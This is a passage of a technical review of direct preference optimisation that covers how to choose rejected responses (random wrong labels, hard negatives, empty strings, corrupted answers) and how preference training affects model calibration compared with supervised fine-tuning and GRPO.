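| DPO, one wrong item | 63.42 | 49.47 | 63.81 |
| DPO, three wrong items as separate pairs | 64.13 | 49.47 | 66.28 |
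| Softmax-DPO, three wrong items | 64.77 | 52.63 | 66.61 |

On Goodreads, most of the gain came from having more wrong items, and the new loss added only 0.3 points. On MovieLens, the new loss accounts for the whole gain, but that gain is equivalent to getting 50 answers right out of 95 instead of 47. Softmax-DPO has a clearer advantage in compute. With three wrong items, it processes each item once, for a total of four responses, whereas three separate pairs require six. On LastFM, accuracy kept rising up to 15 wrong items, the most tested.

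Chen and colleagues also tried five values of β between 0.1 and 5 on LastFM. Small values reduced both accuracy and the share of answers that named an item on the list. The label calculation assumes that the listed labels share all the probability, but DPO can move probability to text that is not on the list. Very large values prevented the model from learning the ranking, and they settled on 1.

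*On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds wrong items with less computation. It shares each user's rejected items with similar users in the same training batch and reuses the log-probabilities already computed. Adding this sharing to Softmax-DPO raised accuracy from 66.61% to 74.08% on Goodreads and from 64.48% to 68.57% on LastFM, far larger gains than those from increasing the number of wrong items from one to three. In the paper's own method, sharing turned three sampled items per user into 33, and sampling more brought no further gain.

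The reused log-probabilities are conditional on another user's prompt, so Z(x) no longer cancels and DPO's derivation does not apply. Ding and colleagues limit the resulting error by sharing log-probabilities only between users whose histories are similar according to SASRec.

### When the wrong answer is right

A harder wrong answer is also more likely to be acceptable. The data only record what a user picked, so a rejected item may be a false negative, one the user never saw but would have liked. Suppose 20 items in a catalogue of 12,000 would please a user as much as the recorded one, and 10 of these are in the model's top 50. A rejected item drawn at random from the catalogue has a 0.17% chance of being a false negative, compared with 20% for one drawn from the top 50.

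Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE*, tested how hard the rejected item should be to distinguish from the correct one. Their model is a recommender with 1.6 million parameters, not a language model. It scores every item in a shop's catalogue using purchase histories, pictures and descriptions. They first trained it with the ordinary classification loss alone, then added a DPO loss. The results below are for Amazon's Toys and Games data, which has 11,924 items. NDCG@5 is 1 when the correct item comes first, less when it comes second to fifth, and 0 otherwise.

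| Rejected item | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 0.0495 |
| Random | 0.0491 |
| Highest-scoring wrong item | 0.0497 |
| Random item from the 50 highest-scoring | 0.0521 |

Using random rejected items did not improve this measure, and using the single hardest item barely did. Sampling from the top 50 improved the score by 5%. In a further test, sampling from the top 50 also did better than sampling from the top 10, 20 or 100. With 19,412 users, each score has a sampling error of up to about 0.0016, so the lead of 0.0024 over using the hardest item is suggestive but far from certain. The full model also has an extra component that the version without DPO may lack. Without that component, DPO with top-50 sampling scored 0.0516, so most of the improvement remains.

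Huang and colleagues attribute the poor result with the hardest item to false negatives. Their rule excludes only the recorded item from rejection, so it could well reject an item that the same user bought later. But they infer the false negatives from the scores rather than counting them. The result might also be poor because repeatedly pushing down one item leaves the next 49 alone. Checking how often the rejected items appear among users' later purchases would give a minimum count of false negatives and help to separate the two explanations.

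Bai and colleagues avoid much of the problem by rejecting only items that the user rated three stars or lower out of five. Ding and colleagues use SASRec's scores to lower the target margin in batches where many rejected items look doubtful. With shared items, this adjustment added 2.2 points on Goodreads and 1.6 on LastFM. Without shared items, it did no better on Goodreads than using no target margin.

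In classification, false negatives occur when categories overlap or annotators disagree. If there are five labels and one besides the chosen label is also defensible, a random wrong label will be that one in a quarter of the pairs, whereas the wrong label the model rates most likely may be it almost every time. With little data, the model learns that a good answer is wrong, but with enough data, similar inputs supply pairs with the two labels reversed, which compensate.

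### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

In theory, with unlimited data, DPO with random wrong labels is no more accurate than fine-tuning on the true labels. Fine-tuning already gives the highest probability to the most frequent label for each input. DPO favours the same label if the reference model gives all labels equal probability or β is small enough, but it can do worse if a larger β preserves the reference model's errors. Any improvement in practice must therefore come from learning better from limited data.

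Results in recommendation are mixed. Chen and colleagues found that DPO with one random wrong item did better overall than fine-tuning alone. Liao and colleagues found gains of 1.2 and 1.8 points on two datasets and a small loss on the third. Huang and colleagues found that random rejected items made almost no difference.

Even the gains may come from extra training rather than from the rejected items. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for up to five epochs and then ran three epochs of preference training, while Liao and colleagues used one epoch for each stage. The models with preference training had therefore seen the correct answers more often than models that were only fine-tuned. Continuing to fine-tune for the same number of steps would show how much of the gain comes from the extra training.

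Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Reflector*, used DPO on a task with two labels. Their model is given screenshots from before and after an action on a phone and classifies the action as a valid or invalid step towards the user's goal. They trained it on 880 examples in four steps: supervised fine-tuning, further fine-tuning on GPT-5.2's answers, GRPO and DPO. For the DPO step, they sampled responses from the model and paired correct verdicts with incorrect ones. An input provides no pairs if all its samples give the same verdict, much as ties provide none when a developer samples wrong labels from the model.

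The finished model was right on 82.16% of 1,082 test cases, compared with 73.11% for the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B. That difference reflects all four steps together, so it doesn't show how much DPO contributed. The rejected responses also contained full explanations, which gave the model far more to learn from than a bare "yes" or "no".

None of these experiments tested random wrong labels on ordinary documents or clinical notes. Such tasks often have few labels and many examples of each, so fine-tuning has many chances to learn the differences between labels. Random rejected items added little even for a shop with 12,000 items and about 14 purchases of each, where fine-tuning has far fewer chances to learn such differences. A developer sorting clinical notes into five categories should therefore expect random wrong labels to add little accuracy, and would do better to compare DPO with a fine-tuning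 run of the same length before adopting it.

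## Empty answers as rejected responses

Open questions don't come with a list of wrong labels, so to find a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, a developer has to sample answers and check them, and a good model may produce few wrong ones. An empty string needs no sampling or checking. It also avoids the risk of rejecting a correct trivia answer because it uses a different name from the reference. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, used empty strings as the rejected responses for GSM8K and TriviaQA.

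Empty answers may save less computation than expected. According to the *TRL documentation*, Hugging Face's widely used library for training language models processes the chosen and rejected responses together and pads them all to the length of the longest. An empty answer next to a 100-token one therefore takes as much processing as another 100-token answer, unless the developer turns on the padding-free option.

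The effect of an empty rejected answer on training depends on whether the answer still contains a token after the software prepares it. The results below are calculated from the DPO loss rather than taken from a study.

### If the end-of-response token remains

The rejected response is then the end-of-response token alone. Let q be the probability that the policy ends its response at the first position, and q_ref the same probability under the reference model. The loss is

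loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [q / q_ref])

The first position works like the earlier example with one-token responses. If each logit is a separate parameter, a step adds s to the logit of the chosen response's first token and subtracts s from the end token's logit. The rejected response has no further tokens, so from the second position on, each step does what supervised fine-tuning would do, scaled by β × σ(−margin). Training on the pair amounts to fine-tuning on the chosen response plus a push against stopping immediately.

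A chat model rarely gives an empty answer, so training it further against empty answers changes little. Suppose the reference model gives one with a probability of 10⁻⁶. Lowering this to 10⁻¹² adds 13.8 to the log-ratio gap but changes at most one answer in a million. The log-probability can keep falling without limit, and the loss approaches zero as it does.

Likelihood displacement can also lower the loss. If the probability of a short chosen answer drops from 0.6 to 0.3 while that of the empty answer drops from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², the difference between their log-ratios is 13.1. At β = 0.05 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.42, even though the 0.3 of probability lost by the chosen answer may have gone to a wrong answer.

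Every comparison in such a dataset is between an empty answer and a non-empty one. Right answers are never compared with wrong ones, so the comparisons carry no information about correctness. That information comes only from the chosen responses, as in supervised fine-tuning. The comparison itself only trains the model to give an answer, which is useful if the model often returns nothing.

Rejecting empty answers may also make responses longer, because the model needs the end token to finish the chosen response. If that token has a probability of 0.95 at the final position, the step raises its logit there by only 0.05s but lowers its logit at the first position by s. If more than a twentieth of the downward push carries over to the final position through shared parameters, the model becomes less likely to stop where it should. The effect is partly self-limiting, because the upward push grows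 as the end token's probability at the final position falls.

### If no token remains

The probability of a response with no tokens is a product with no factors, which equals 1. Its logarithm is 0 under both the policy and the reference model, so the rejected term disappears. Writing g for the log-ratio of the chosen response, the loss and its gradient are

loss = −log σ(βg)

∇loss = −β × σ(−βg) × ∇log π(y_w | x)

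This is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning multiplied by a weight. The weight starts at β/2 and shrinks as the chosen response gains probability. If the chosen response falls below its reference probability, the weight rises above β/2.

When the rejected response has no tokens, not even an end token, the loss on a pair can fall below its starting value only if the chosen response becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. If the end token remains, the loss can also fall through likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely but the rejected response's likelihood falls further.

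### Worked numbers at β = 0.05

The chosen response's log-ratio can be at most the negative of its log-probability under the reference model, because a log-probability cannot exceed 0. The table shows this maximum for a 100-token response, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). It also shows the weight σ(−margin) and the loss that would remain if the chosen response had probability 1 and the rejected response contributed nothing to the margin.

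| Average probability per token (geometric mean) | Maximum gain | Remaining weight | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 69.3 nats | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 22.3 nats | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 5.1 nats | 0.44 | 0.57 |

A response that the model sampled itself is likely to be near the bottom of the table, because the model already gives its tokens high probability. If the rejected response is empty, training on such a response is almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning, since the weight can fall only from 0.50 to 0.44. Even at a probability of 0.80 per token, the weight can fall by at most half.

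If the end token remains, it can contribute the rest of the gap. The weight reaches 0.01 at a gap of 92 nats. With an average of 0.80 per token, the chosen response can contribute at most 22 nats, so the end token's log-probability would have to fall by about 70. That would reduce the probability of an empty answer from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻³⁶. A margin of 1 requires a gap of only 20 nats. If the chosen response contributes 5, the end token has to contribute 15 by becoming about 3.3 million times less likely.

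At first, the chosen response may still contribute more to the margin's growth than the end token does. Suppose every chosen token has a probability of 0.8 and each logit is a separate parameter. A small first step raises the chosen response's log-probability by about 4s to 8s, depending on how the remaining 0.2 is spread over other tokens, and lowers the end token's by 1.8s. Once the chosen tokens reach a probability of 0.95, each step raises the chosen response's log-probability by only 0.3s to 0.5s and lowers the end token's by 1.95s, so the margin then grows mostly because the empty answer becomes less likely.

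In a real network, the end token may dominate much earlier, because the chosen answers differ from question to question, but training on any pair lowers the probability of the same end token at the start of a response. The model can quickly learn not to start with that token and apply this rule to the whole dataset.

A small β limits the consequences. Suppose the end token's log-probability has fallen by 20 on every prompt while the log-probabilities of the chosen responses have not changed. At β = 0.05, the margin is 1 and the chosen responses still have a weight of 0.27. At β = 1, the weight is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so training would effectively end before the model had learned anything about the answers.

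### What the software does with an empty string

According to Hugging Face's 2025 TRL documentation, the function that prepares a pair of responses always adds an end token to both. In the documentation's example, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer, the rejected response " green" becomes two tokens, one for the word and one for the end of the text. An empty rejected response should therefore become the end token alone.

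Chat data usually lead to the same result. TRL automatically applies the model's chat template to data stored as messages, according to Hugging Face's 2026 guide *DPO Trainer*. Such templates normally close each message with an end-of-turn marker, so an empty message still has at least one token. Xie and colleagues used ChatML, a format of this kind, so their empty answers probably kept an end marker, although they do not describe how they tokenised the answers.

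A developer who writes a custom loss could end up with a rejected response that has no tokens. The example code in Hugging Face's *Training customization* multiplies each token's log-probability by a mask, which is 1 for response tokens and 0 elsewhere, and adds up the results. If the mask is all zeros, the sum is 0 for both the trained model and the reference model. The example also replaces the logistic loss with a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). With no rejected tokens, this loss raises the chosen response's log-probability with a constant gradient weight of β until it is 1/β nats above the reference model's value, or 20 nats at β = 0.05. The gradient is then zero.

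Truncation can also remove an empty answer's only token. A TRL user, jdebaer, reported this problem in version 0.16.0 in *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*. The software padded short sequences at the end, then cut every sequence in the batch to its last 1,024 positions. If the longest sequence has 1,500 tokens, the cut removes the first 476 positions. A 300-token prompt with an empty answer is then reduced to padding. With a 400-token chosen response, the same prompt is also lost, but the last 224 tokens of the response remain. The missing answer enters the loss with a log-probability of 0. The user planned to filter out such pairs.

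Keeping the start of the sequence and cutting the end creates a different problem. A guide to the trainer on Mintlify, a documentation host, gives this as the default, again with a limit of 1,024 tokens. A 900-token prompt would leave room for only 124 tokens of a 300-token chosen response, which would lose its end token, while the empty answer would keep its end token. Training would then lower the probability of the end token at the first position without raising it at the end of that chosen response, increasing the risk of answers that run on.

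A developer can check which case applies by printing the token IDs of one prepared pair. If all the rejected responses are empty, the developer can also check their average implicit reward, which Hugging Face lists among the logged values. This average stays at exactly 0 if no token remains, but normally starts at 0 and falls if the end token is present. The logs also include the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, but this can reach 100% without any improvement in correctness.

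### Unequal lengths and accidental empty records

TRL also offers a loss that divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. This makes the imbalance worse if the empty response keeps its end token. The 100-token response with an average probability of 0.80 per token can contribute at most 0.22 nats to the gap instead of 22, while the end token's contribution still has no limit. The push on the end token is 100 times as strong as the push on each token of the chosen response. If the empty response has no tokens at all, the average is zero divided by zero, which the software has to handle separately.

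Empty responses can also enter a preference dataset by accident, for example when a model returns nothing. Methods that rate the quality of each pair do not necessarily reduce the influence of these responses. The raters in SP²DPO, which sets a separate β for each pair, would probably rate the difference between a real answer and an empty one as large and certain. He and colleagues' formula would then give the pair a β close to the maximum of 0.3. At β = 0.3, the pair's weight falls to 0.01 when the gap reaches 15. A drop in the end token's probability from 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻¹³ is enough to produce that gap.

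Accidentally leaving the chosen response empty is more harmful than leaving the rejected one empty, because training then makes the model more likely to stop immediately and less likely to give the real answer in the rejected field. Developers should check both fields for empty text before training.

### What a real wrong answer adds

The question about Australia's capital shows how much information an empty answer leaves out. Suppose the model's first token is almost always either "Canberra" or "Sydney", and the chosen response is "Canberra." The table shows how much one step widens the gap between the two cities' logits, assuming each logit is a separate parameter and s is the same in every case.

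| Rejected response | "Canberra" starts at 60% | "Canberra" starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| No token, or supervised fine-tuning | 0.8s | 1.2s |
| End token only | 1.0s | 1.0s |
| "Sydney." | 2.0s | 2.0s |

Rejecting the wrong city has about twice the effect of rejecting an empty answer. The end token row also shows that rejecting an empty answer helps whichever city the model already favours, which is the squeezing effect on a small scale. Compared with fine-tuning, the push on the end token adds 0.2s to the gap when "Canberra" is ahead but subtracts 0.2s when "Sydney" is ahead.

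Sampling from the policy is the most direct way to find its real mistakes. Guo and colleagues sampled pairs for their model that checks actions on a phone. Both responses in a pair followed the same four-part format, and the preference depended only on the final verdict, so a response with good reasoning and a wrong verdict could still be rejected.

The amount of sampling needed to find a wrong answer depends on how often the model fails. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, eight samples include at least one wrong answer for 57% of questions. Real errors tend to cluster on hard questions, so the share would be lower. If the model always answers a question correctly, sampling provides no wrong answer to reject, but using an empty string instead adds little information.

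Xie and colleagues did not compare empty answers with sampled wrong ones, although their procedure could supply both. For each GSM8K question, they sampled several solutions from the model and took the first correct one as the chosen response. They used incorrect solutions elsewhere, to train the model to judge its own answers. Replacing the empty strings with these incorrect solutions, while keeping the chosen responses the same, would show how much the model had missed by training with empty strings.

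### Corrupted answers and format-only pairs

Developers can also make a wrong answer by changing one detail in a correct one. One example in Hugging Face's guide pairs "It is blue." with "It is green." as answers to a question about the sky. The first two words are the same in both responses, so their log-probabilities cancel exactly and training has no direct effect on them. Training mainly changes the probabilities of "blue" and "green".

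In a 100-token solution with an error at token 90, the first 89 tokens cancel in the same way. This focuses training on the error but does not reinforce the correct working before it. A developer who wants to reinforce that working as well has to add a supervised fine-tuning term. The error should also be one the policy might make. Replacing a sum with a random number often produces an answer the policy would never give, which wastes the pair, as an implausible wrong label does.

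Corrupted answers also carry a greater risk of likelihood displacement, because they are so similar to the chosen responses. The CHES score, which rises with this risk, gives a rough comparison. If every hidden embedding has length 1 and any two different ones have an inner product of 0.5, the score for a 100-token chosen response is about −5,000 with an empty answer that keeps its end token, −50 with an unrelated 100-token solution, and −5 with a corrupted copy that differs from token 90 onwards. The empty answer scores so low mainly because it is short.

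In a format-only pair, both responses contain the same answer, but only the chosen one follows the required format. For a mathematics problem, the chosen response might put the final number on its own line while the rejected one leaves it in the middle of a sentence. Such a pair carries no information about correctness, but it can correct a formatting fault that the model has. If 8% of a model's answers are right but an automatic checker cannot read them, fixing the format could raise the model's benchmark score by up to 8 percentage points without improving its mathematics.

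Developers can also train format and correctness separately. Guo and colleagues gave a bonus for correctly formatted output during GRPO, then used DPO to train on pairs of right and wrong verdicts.

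## What a controlled comparison shows about confidence

A model's confidence is useful if it helps people find the answers that need checking. Xie and colleagues tested how the training method affects this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same tasks in three separate runs, one each with SFT, DPO and GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to each prompt. The DPO run used random wrong labels and empty answers as its rejected responses.

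### Turning probabilities into confidence

When a language model classifies text, it usually gives some probability to words that are not among the listed labels. Xie and colleagues measure confidence by dividing the chosen label's probability by the total for all the listed labels. Suppose a news classifier gives "World" a probability of 0.45, "Business" 0.10, "Sports" 0.03 and "Science" 0.02, and the remaining 0.40 goes to other openings such as "The". The normalised confidence in "World" is then 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, rather than 0.45.

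Mathematics and trivia questions have no such list, so the model writes an answer and then receives the prompt "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No." Its confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The software retrieves only the 20 most likely tokens and treats the rest as having probability zero, so if "No" is not among the 20, the confidence is exactly 1.

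### Two measures of good confidence

Suppose a model gives six answers with these confidences:

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across equal-sized groups of answers, sorted by confidence. With two groups of three, the upper group has a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.67, and the lower group 0.60 and 0.33. The gaps are 0.23 and 0.27, so the ECE is 0.25. Xie and colleagues use ten groups.

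AUROC is the probability that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has nine pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. One pair is in the wrong order (the correct answer at 0.70 and the wrong one at 0.85), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

Subtracting 0.25 from every confidence would cut the ECE to 0.02 without changing the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidences. Giving all six answers a confidence of 0.5 and treating them as one group would reduce the ECE to zero, but it would also lower the AUROC to 0.5, making the confidence useless for finding mistakes.

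Normalising the confidence raised the average AUROC from 0.538 to 0.748 for Gemma-3-4B and from 0.755 to 0.806 for Qwen3-4B, but made almost no difference for GLM-4-9B.

### Three training runs from one model

The classification tasks were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), AG News (news topics), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). The other tasks were GSM8K and two versions of TriviaQA, one with retrieved documents and one without. Xie and colleagues drew 5,000 training examples per task. They also trained the model to judge its own answers, using a mix of correct and incorrect ones.

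DPO used the SFT targets as chosen responses, with β set to 0.05. The rejected responses were random wrong labels for classification and self-evaluation, and empty strings for GSM8K and TriviaQA. Every run lasted 1,600 steps. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.18% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.00% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
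| GRPO | 80.58% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.28% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT did best on all three measures. DPO came within a point of SFT's accuracy but had more than three times the calibration error. In the tenth of BoolQ answers with the lowest confidence, both models were right 58% of the time, but the average confidence was 0.607 after SFT and 0.969 after DPO.

DPO lowered AUROC most on GSM8K, from 0.773 to 0.629. Based on the per-group results, someone who checked the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence would have found 54% of the starting model's mistakes, 79% of the SFT model's and 37% of the DPO model's.

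### How the objectives differ

Xie and colleagues attribute these results to the training objectives. SFT maximises the likelihood of the data, which pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. DPO maximises the likelihood of preferences, and they argue that it pushes the model towards overconfidence because the DPO loss depends on the gap between the two responses, not on their absolute probabilities.

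*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports the first half of this argument with a theory that predicts that, under certain conditions, models trained with the SFT loss will be calibrated. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO, but does not rule it out.

A preference loss does not have to produce overconfidence, so the explanation of DPO is incomplete. With random wrong labels, a β of 1 and a reference model that favours neither answer, the optimal policy matches the true label frequencies, as it does in SFT. This run instead used a β of 0.05 and a reference model that was already overconfident. At this β, the optimum raises the label odds to the 20th power and multiplies the result by the reference model's odds. In its lowest BoolQ group, the reference model was right 55% of the time with an average confidence of 0.939.

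If a network could not tell the questions in that group apart, SFT would lower its confidence to 55%. DPO would multiply the reference odds of 15.4 to 1 by (0.55/0.45)²⁰, or about 55, giving odds of about 850 to 1 and a confidence of 99.9%. The actual run moved in the predicted direction but stopped well short of this, with a confidence of 96.9% in its lowest group.

### Why the calibration error fell

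According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence. This is true relative to SFT, but not always relative to the starting model. Compared with the starting model, GRPO slightly improved both ECE and AUROC, while DPO reduced ECE from 0.163 to 0.117 but worsened AUROC.

Xie and colleagues attribute the fall in DPO's ECE to higher accuracy, and the classification results are consistent with this. Averaged over those four tasks, confidence rose from 0.985 to 0.994, but accuracy rose more, from 82.0% to 87.5%, so the gap between them narrowed.

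This cannot explain the TriviaQA results, because accuracy fell slightly on both versions. Without documents, accuracy went from 54.2% to 53.3% while the ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.172. The ECE improved because average confidence dropped from 0.72 to 0.53, almost exactly the model's accuracy. Yet most individual confidences were still close to 0 or 1. The table shows four of the ten groups, counting from the lowest confidence.

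| Group | Starting model: correct | Starting model: confidence | DPO: correct | DPO: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 23.9% | 0.234 | 17.8% | 0.000 |
| Fourth | 34.3% | 0.977 | 27.1% | 0.000 |
| Fifth | 45.4% | 1.000 | 41.8% | 0.294 |
| Sixth | 59.5% | 1.000 | 62.2% | 1.000 |

Xie and colleagues remark that after DPO, confidence jumps from near 0 to near 1 at an accuracy of about 50%. The formula for random wrong labels can account for this threshold. Suppose 34% of a group of answers are correct and the starting model's confidence in them is 0.977. Raising the odds that an answer is correct (0.34/0.66) to the 20th power and multiplying by the starting model's odds of "Yes" (0.977/0.023) gives a confidence of about 0.0001. At the same starting confidence, the optimum switches from "No" to "Yes" when about 45% of the answers are correct. This calculation assumes that the proportion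 of correct answers was similar in the self-evaluation data and the test.

GRPO produced much the same threshold. Its reward was 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, so the best policy always gives the verdict more likely to be right. DPO with a very small β has nearly the same optimum.

The DPO model was therefore underconfident in many of its TriviaQA answers, including the fourth group, where 27% were correct at a confidence of zero. Here, a lower average ECE means that underconfidence had partly replaced overconfidence.

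### Where the ranking got worse

The fall in DPO's average AUROC comes almost entirely from GSM8K. Across the other six tasks, average AUROC was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after. Among those six, AUROC fell from 0.817 to 0.761 on BoolQ but rose from 0.809 to 0.850 on HellaSwag and from 0.829 to 0.851 on TriviaQA without documents. The GSM8K result is probably not due to chance, because an AUROC based on 80 to 100 mistakes has a sampling error of about 0.03.

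The experiment cannot show that the empty strings caused the GSM8K result, though they are an obvious possible cause. GSM8K confidence came from the Yes/No question, and the model was trained on that question with pairs of right and wrong verdicts, not empty strings. TriviaQA also used empty strings for its answers, yet its AUROC improved without documents. The empty strings may still have affected GSM8K confidence indirectly, through shared parameters or by changing which problems the model got wrong.

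A more likely cause is that the confidences had become too extreme to rank. In the starting model, average confidence rounded to 1.000 in each of the eight most confident GSM8K groups, yet accuracy rose from 90% in the lowest of them to nearly 99% in the highest, so tiny differences in confidence still carried information. In the DPO model, accuracy in the same eight groups stayed between 93% and 98%, with little trend. BoolQ shows the same flattening.

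The limit of 20 tokens may have contributed. If DPO pushed "No" out of the top 20 for many answers, those answers would all have a confidence of exactly 1 and their order would be arbitrary. GSM8K is especially prone to such ties because even the model's least certain answers are mostly right. If 80% of a group of answers are correct, the label odds are 4 to 1, which become about a trillion to one when raised to the 20th power. If ties are the cause, some of the lost information is still in the model and could be recovered by computing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly.

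### Differences between the runs

DPO trained on fewer examples than SFT, although Xie and colleagues describe the training data as identical. SFT used 32 examples per step and DPO used 16 pairs, for totals of 51,200 examples and 25,600 pairs. DPO's learning rate was also half that of SFT. More DPO training would probably have made the confidences more extreme, so these differences may have improved DPO's measured calibration and lowered its accuracy.

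The study used one model for all its training runs and included only one DPO run, with one value of β and one way of building pairs for each task, so it cannot separate the effects of these choices. A run at β = 1 would test how much of the overconfidence comes from amplification. To find the cause of the GSM8K result, one could run the empty-string test proposed earlier, add a training run without the self-evaluation pairs, and then have every model judge the same fixed set of answers.

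SFT also had the advantage of training on correct labels for the same seven benchmarks that supplied the test questions. SFT on general chat data may have a different effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) lists SFT and RLHF among the training stages that worsen the calibration of pretrained models. The good result here supports fine-tuning on correct answers to a task as a way to calibrate a model for that task.

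### Overconfidence in other preference-trained models

Several other studies found overconfidence after preference training, though they measured confidence differently. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On CommonsenseQA, models trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave high scores, while their fine-tuned predecessors gave a wider range of scores.

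Leng and colleagues traced this to the reward. They attached high and low confidence scores to otherwise identical answers, and the reward models preferred the high-confidence versions even when people had rejected the answer. They found the same preference in the implicit reward of Tulu-2-DPO-7B. This bias could make a model overconfident even without training on questions about confidence.

The results also show how higher accuracy can keep overconfidence from showing up in the ECE. When Llama3-8B answered without writing out its reasoning, PPO lowered the ECE on four of the six test datasets, and accuracy rose on all four.

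*Forward versus Backward* (2026) measured how often a model recognised its own mistakes when checking its work. The rate fell from 67.8% before DPO to about 45% after it, although accuracy improved. The fall may be partly due to a general shift towards approving answers, so the rate of false alarms, where the model flags a correct answer as wrong, matters too.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 trivia questions. It counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. Mistral-7B gave 97 such answers before instruction tuning and 1,366 after, and the increase across the five models ranged from 10-fold to 35-fold. These comparisons cover all of post-training, so they cannot isolate the effect of preference training.

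Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, because it persisted when they removed the chat formatting from the prompts. By their counts, however, the weights seem to play a smaller role. For LLaMA-3-8B, the pretrained model gave 18 confident wrong answers, and the tuned model gave 637 with the chat format but only 108 without it. The weights alone therefore account for about 15% of the increase in that model, compared with 34% in Qwen3-8B and 51% in Mistral-7B.

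Their experiment with repeated DPO is better evidence about DPO itself. Mistral-7B gave 1,615 confident wrong answers before this training, 1,630 after one epoch and 2,409 after eight. From the first epoch to the tenth, ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. One epoch did almost no harm, which fits the earlier calculation that the optimum is extreme but takes a long time to reach.

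### Repairing confidence after training

Temperature scaling, the simplest repair, divides the logits by a number chosen to minimise the calibration error on labelled examples. With two labels, dividing by 10 turns a confidence of 0.969 into 0.585. Scaling doesn't change the model's top answer. With two labels, it also preserves the order of the confidences, so it cannot improve AUROC.

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model favours the chosen response more strongly than people do, much as the optimal policy does at a small β. They compared temperature scaling with further fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The table gives the ECE for three DPO-trained models on held-out questions from the same datasets.

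| Model | After DPO | Temperature scaling | Further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Fine-tuning also raised accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points. On a dataset not used in training, the two repairs were equally good for the Llama model, and fine-tuning was clearly better for the other two models. More intensive training raised the Llama model's accuracy on the original datasets from 62% to 83%, but left an ECE of 0.090 even with an added penalty for miscalibration. Training too long for accuracy can therefore undo some of the improvement in calibration.

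Both repairs need labelled examples. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) avoids this by using the pretrained model's confidence on unlabelled questions as a guide. This may not suit reasoning models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested five Qwen3 models and found that confidence taken from the pretrained versions did poorly compared with self-consistency, the agreement between repeated answers from the trained model. But self-consistency can miss errors that the model repeats, and Huang and colleagues found that 68% of confident trivia errors came back when they sampled the question again.

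Developers can also change the preference training itself. Huang and colleagues put a ceiling of at most 3.8 on the margin, beyond which a pair no longer affects training. In the ten-epoch experiment, this kept accuracy at 47.6% and left 1,480 confident errors, compared with 2,137 under ordinary DPO. The ECE still rose to 0.363. An ordinary DPO pair already has a weight of only 0.02 at a margin of 3.8, so the ceiling removes a small effect that matters mainly in long runs. After one epoch, it had cut confident errors by just 2%.

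Another option is to use preference pairs that differ in stated confidence. Leng and colleagues add pairs in which the same answer appears with high and low confidence. They prefer the high-confidence version if the answer was originally chosen and the low-confidence version if it was rejected. They report a lower ECE than with ordinary DPO and no loss of accuracy. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses DPO similarly for long factual answers. Both answers in a pair contain the same claims, but the chosen one has corrected confidence scores, so training focuses on the scores. Both papers are further evidence that DPO's effect on confidence depends on the pairs.

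*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) made a similar change in reinforcement learning, training OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with a reward for calibration as well as correctness. On the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, the ECE was 0.09, compared with 0.38 when the reward covered only correctness, and accuracy was nearly the same. AUROC improved less, from 0.51 to 0.58, so the model's confidence was much more accurate on average but still a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

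Xie and colleagues recommend a short round of SFT after reinforcement learning. Their SFT run tests this remedy, because its starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already been trained with GRPO. They did not apply SFT to the models from their own GRPO and DPO runs.

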